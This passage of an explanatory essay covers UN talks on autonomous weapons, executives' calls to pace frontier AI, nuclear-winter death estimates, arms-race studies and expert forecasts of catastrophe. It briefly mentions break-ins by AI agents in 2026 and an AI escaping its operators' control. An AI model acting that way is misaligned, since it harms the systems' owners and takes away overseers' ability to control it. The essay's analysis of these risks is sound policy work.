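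About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia led the resistance. It argues that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, and it delayed the start of the conference by demanding limits on the role of the European Union and campaign groups, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Russians had not acted in good faith but the Americans had sought a compromise. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement.

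China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new binding protocol or said they were open to one. China was offering to give up less than it seemed. In 2018 it described the weapons it wanted to ban as ones that nobody could switch off once they had started, and few commanders would want such a weapon anyway. China could also expect Russia or the United States to block a treaty, so supporting one carried little risk. The United States could test how serious China was by proposing a precise rule and seeing whether China accepted it.

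### Is it too late for autonomous weapons?

It is too late to ban autonomous weapons before anyone uses them, but states may still be able to act before they become common. Activists say that drones able to choose and strike targets by themselves have been used in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots urged governments before the November conference to act "before these systems become entrenched in military practice" (Human Rights Watch (2026)). The planned American command for autonomous warfare is an example of what they fear, because its officers will have a professional interest in keeping the weapons.

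The number of countries that must agree is also growing. The UN human rights office has warned that unless governments prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could acquire them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). A treaty between governments would not bind those groups, though it could make the weapons harder for them to buy.

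Governments have sometimes banned weapons long after they became common. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, yet by 2023 countries had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared under a convention agreed in 1993. Several countries missed their deadlines, and Syria failed to declare all its chemical weapons, as the UN notes. But inspectors could at least watch chemical shells being destroyed, whereas a country could remove a drone's autonomous software for an inspection and reinstall it the next day.

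A group of willing countries could also write a treaty without Russia's consent, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This could be quick. One campaigner at the November talks noted that countries have agreed treaties in 15 months. But it would do little to slow the race between the great powers, because the United States, China and Russia never joined either of the earlier bans. Governments can also abandon a ban when a neighbour threatens them. Several countries have left the landmine treaty, Swissinfo notes, including some that fear a Russian invasion.

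Rules on use may be more realistic than a ban on possession. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Armies could still use automatic defences against missiles under such rules. Compliance would be difficult to verify, but a clear rule would give military lawyers and commanders a reason to refuse some weapons.

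AI in nuclear command is a better candidate for an early ban, since no government is known to have handed the launch decision to AI. In 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Their votes don't show that they want AI to launch missiles, because the resolution also covered communications and called for human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal nuclear powers dislike being pressed on. A narrower promise about launch orders would commit them to less.

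### Calls to slow down frontier AI

Frontier AI is at an earlier stage, at least if the aim is to prevent superintelligence from being built unsafely. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so nobody would have to give one up. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace development.

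Industries rarely ask for limits on their main product, and the fact that some AI executives have done so weakens the argument that companies will always resist limits once they have something to lose. But leading companies may also benefit from rules that hold back those behind them, and other executives disagree. Rendall and colleagues note that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had called in August for actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

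Washington has shown little interest in slowing down. President Trump said a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. The accord he later signed with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors is voluntary. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build artificial general intelligence modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Beijing has agreed to discuss AI incidents and human control with Washington, but those talks would not limit how fast Chinese companies develop their models. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet bent on racing, an American offer to slow down would be more useful now than after China had committed to a race.

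In some ways, AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most of it, that it is already valuable throughout the economy, and that its dangers are less obvious than those of a bomb. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. But today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did then, and their interests are less opposed.

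The failure to limit multiple warheads suggests starting with the limits that will soon become harder to check. A limit on very large training runs is easiest to check while they still need huge data centres, and better algorithms could remove that need within a few years, whatever the state of diplomacy. Governments could agree on a temporary limit now and revise it every year, which would also address Collingridge's worry about locking in the wrong rule.

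States may not yet have the tools to enforce a limit on military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that humanity can't yet carry out arms control for AI safely, and calls for research to make it possible. That research is worth starting early because it commits nobody to a limit. But if governments wait for perfect tools before acting, data centres may be much harder to find by the time the tools are ready.

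Late intervention could still do some good. After a company had built a dangerous model, governments could restrict who used it, keep it away from weapons and protect it from theft. Governments made large cuts late in the nuclear arms race, from about 70,000 warheads worldwide in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* credits the agreements of the 1970s with preparing the way for these cuts, though the end of the Cold War probably did more. Those agreements could come late because warheads stay in storage until someone decides to use them. But if an AI had already escaped its operators' control, governments might have no time left to negotiate.

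## How likely is mutual destruction, and how bad would it be?

How much governments should give up to slow an AI race depends on how likely the race is to end in destruction and how bad that would be. The damage from a nuclear war is easier to estimate than the likelihood, although researchers' estimates still differ by billions of deaths.

### Deaths from the bombs and from hunger

Most of the victims of a nuclear war might live far from any explosion. Soot from burning cities could reach the stratosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and nine colleagues estimated how many people would starve. They put different amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries. They then worked out how many people each country could feed in the second year, once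 it had eaten its stored food.

| War | Warheads on cities | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | Deaths from hunger by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| Attacks on the United States, Russia, China and four American allies | 4,400 | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

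In the last case, cropland would cool by almost 15°C on average, and harvests would provide about 90 per cent fewer calories within three or four years. The estimates assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. They leave out cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses and unusual foods such as seaweed, which might save some people. If people ate all the animals' grain, wasted nothing and shared the food equally, the world could still feed everyone after the largest war between India and Pakistan, but not after the great-power war.

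That war is probably larger than a real one would be. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) assumes 2,000 warheads in a large war between major powers, and some would hit military targets outside cities. If soot decreased in proportion to the number of warheads, 1,000 warheads on cities would produce about 34 million tonnes. By Xia and colleagues' estimates, that much soot would still starve nearly 2 billion people.

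### Would the smoke rise high enough?

Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) finds that they tend to divide by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests affect their judgement, because the case for being able to strike first is weaker if a strike would endanger the attacker's own harvests. He adds that the university scientists have not been politically neutral either.

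Rain removes smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but smoke in the stratosphere can stay for years. Whether smoke rises that high depends partly on how large and hot the fires are, which depends on what a modern city contains and how much of it burns. A nuclear blast can put out some fires and start others, and it leaves rubble that may burn differently from standing buildings. The National Academies consider fires and their emissions among the most uncertain parts of the problem, along with how people would respond.

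Wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 showed that sunlight can heat smoke and lift it high into the stratosphere. But each put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest case in the table. The National Academies did no modelling of their own, excluded radioactive fallout and gave no death toll. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

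The dispute over smoke matters less to the warring states than to everyone else. Even a fraction of 360 million direct deaths would outweigh anything the rivals could gain, so the war would count as mutual destruction even if rain quickly washed out all the smoke. But smoke could determine the fate of countries that stayed out of the war, and of a state that struck first and escaped retaliation. If the university scientists are right, the attacker's own harvests would fail, an outcome they call "self-assured destruction".

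### What would losing control cost?

Estimates of the harm from an uncontrolled AI rest on much less evidence, because no superintelligence exists to test. The estimated harm could range from an expensive computer failure to human extinction, depending on what an analyst assumes about the system's abilities and goals.

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 caused no known deaths. Predicting a global catastrophe from them requires arguing that far more capable systems would misbehave in similar ways, that they could obtain the means to do enormous harm, and that people would fail to stop them. Each claim may be true, but any estimate of the probability of catastrophe mostly reflects how convincing the person making it finds the argument.

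### Do arms races end in war?

There is more evidence about whether arms races lead to war. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between states. Wallace multiplied the growth rates of the two sides' military spending before each dispute and counted a high result as an arms race. Disputes preceded by an arms race ended in war far more often than the others.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised both Wallace's coding and his index. Wallace had counted each pair of opponents in the world wars as a separate case, so two wars supplied many of his examples. His index multiplied the two states' growth rates, which can make a one-sided build-up look like a race. If one state's spending grows by 30 per cent and its rival's by 3 per cent, the product is the same as if both grew by about 9.5 per cent. Diehl's recount of disputes between major powers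 from 1816 to 1970 gave a much weaker result, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

| | Disputes after an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |

Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tried to settle the argument using the critics' own measures. She found that military build-ups made disputes more likely to become wars whichever measure or list of disputes she used, and removing the contested world-war cases made little difference. The link is therefore probably real, though much weaker than Wallace found.

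These studies begin with states that are already in a dispute, so even a reliable figure of this kind would not be the chance that an arms race ends in war. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison argue in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) that earlier research could not separate races that cause escalation from races that deter it. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 do not. Racing makes the first group more cautious, so they have 10 disputes, two of which become wars, while the others have 40 disputes, four of which become wars. Someone who studied only the disputes would conclude that racing doubled the chance of war, from 10 to 20 per cent, even though it halved the number of wars.

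The race may also be a symptom of a dispute that could itself lead to war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, ask researchers to test whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Two states that claim the same territory have a reason both to arm and to fight, and might go to war even if neither built up its forces. Argentina, Brazil and Chile competed to buy battleships before the First World War without fighting one another. Britain and Germany did fight, but their naval race had slowed by 1912 and the war began with a crisis in the Balkans. Their race could still have contributed indirectly, by persuading British leaders that Germany was their main enemy.

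Most of the disputes in these studies also took place before nuclear weapons existed. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that some arms races lead to peace because they give both sides the ability to retaliate, and that some disarming races lead to war because they remove that ability. *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986) objects that this result depends on questionable assumptions about when leaders would attack and what a nuclear war would be like.

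The United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race for four decades without fighting each other directly. But India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, though neither used a nuclear weapon. Perry World House notes that the conflict quickly escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Nuclear weapons may make war rarer but each war more dangerous, and there have been too few nuclear rivals to tell statistically which effect is larger.

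### What forecasters expect

Since history gives no reliable rate, researchers have asked people to estimate one. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Respondents estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The survey also included "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The table compares the answers with those from earlier surveys and converts each into a yearly risk.

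| Question | Year asked | Respondents | Median answer | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will anyone use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047? | 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% | 0.7% |
| Will there be a nuclear attack within ten years? | 2005 | 79 security experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| Will nuclear weapons reduce the population by a tenth by 2050? | 2022 | 12 experts | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| The same | 2022 | 88 superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.06% |
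| Will nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045? | 2024 | 110 experts | 5% | 0.24% |
| The same | 2024 | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |

The later questions describe much larger disasters, so the lower figures in those years do not show that experts became less worried. A sample of the American public estimated the probability of the disaster in the 2024 question at 10 per cent.

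Respondents attributed only part of that risk to the great powers, dividing it fairly evenly among five confrontations: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. If each accounted for a fifth, the first two would make up about 2 percentage points of the experts' 5 per cent estimate. The median expert put the chance of China invading Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

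Better detection of missile submarines did not change the median respondent's forecast. This is some evidence against the fear that new sensors will make a first strike tempting, though respondents may have thought that submarines would remain hard enough to find. They answered between March and May 2024, before the fighting between India and Pakistan and the expiry of New START.

Experts and superforecasters disagree even more about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2 per cent. For nuclear weapons, the figures for 2100 were 8 and 4 per cent.

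*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the experts are probably too pessimistic. People who fear catastrophes may be more likely to choose careers studying them, and respondents who saw a high risk from engineered diseases also tended to see high risks from AI and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters who are too optimistic find out when their predictions fail. The superforecasters probably knew about the dangers, since the two groups had exchanged arguments before giving these forecasts.

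But superforecasters' past accuracy may be weak evidence that they can forecast such questions well. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. Nobody has a record of predicting global AI catastrophes, and if one killed enough people, nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

### Building an estimate from steps

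Another method is to divide a disaster into steps and estimate the chance of each, given that the previous ones have happened. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which 36 experts did this for imaginary crises in 2029 involving the United States and Russia, China or North Korea. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The possible next steps were 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the rival, the rival's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state.

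If each of these five steps has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of reaching the last is 1 in 100,000. If each has a 1 per cent chance, it is 1 in 10 billion. For one crisis with China, the experts' highest and lowest estimates of the chance of the final outcome differed by a factor of about 100 billion billion. Those who gave the smallest numbers probably all meant "practically impossible", but the experts also disagreed about how a crisis would escalate. For each crisis, they named between five and eight different routes as the most likely.

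The method was more useful for finding places to intervene. The experts' answers implied that if a rival put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance that the alert would come before the crisis had caused 100 deaths. Preventing early alerts could therefore be worthwhile even for governments that disagree about the overall risk.

The same method can describe a crisis that an AI failure makes worse. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

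| Step | If the steps are independent | If severe crises make every later step likelier |
|---|---|---|
| A serious crisis between great powers in a given year | 10% | 10% |
| An AI-related failure during the crisis | 20% | 20% |
| Leaders escalate in response | 10% | 16% |
| Nobody stops the escalation before all-out nuclear war | 10% | 18% |
| Risk per year | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 0.06% (1 in 1,700) |

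The right-hand column assumes that half of all crises are mild and half are severe. The last three steps have chances of 4, 2 and 2 per cent in a mild crisis, and 36, 18 and 18 per cent in a severe one. The averages are still 20, 10 and 10 per cent. But an AI failure is nine times as likely in a severe crisis, so if a failure happens, the crisis is probably severe and the later steps are more likely too. Multiplying the averages would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of almost three.

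Dependence can also reduce the risk. In the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev became more anxious to find a way out as war came closer. If escalation frightened leaders enough to cut the probability of the last step from 10 to 2 per cent, the yearly risk in the first column would fall to 1 in 25,000.

Small disagreements about each chance also multiply. If one analyst sets all four chances three times as high as another does, their final estimates differ by a factor of 81. The calculation also covers only one route to destruction. A disarming first strike, an attack on a rival's AI project and a loss of control in peacetime would each need a separate estimate.

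### One year or fifty?

A risk that looks negligible in any one year can become large over a lifetime. If the yearly risk stays at *p*, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The first two rows of the table are close to the rates implied by the superforecasters' and experts' 2024 answers.

| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Chance of no disaster from 1949 to 2026 |
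|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 2% | 12% | 22% | 82% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 46% |

The last column shows how little we can learn about the yearly risk from the peace between nuclear powers since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, there would have been nearly an even chance of that peace lasting until now. The record is evidence against a risk of, say, 5 per cent a year, but it hardly helps us distinguish between the rates in the table.

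The yearly risk is also unlikely to stay the same, and an AI race could concentrate much of the total risk in a short period. If the risk were 1 per cent a year for a dangerous decade and 0.05 per cent a year for the next 40 years, the total over 50 years would be about 11 per cent, most of it from the first decade.

Rendall and colleagues' claim that nuclear deterrence will almost certainly fail in the long run depends on the yearly risk staying above some minimum. Any constant risk, however small, eventually adds up to near-certainty. But if the risk started at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the total probability of failure would never exceed about 18 per cent.
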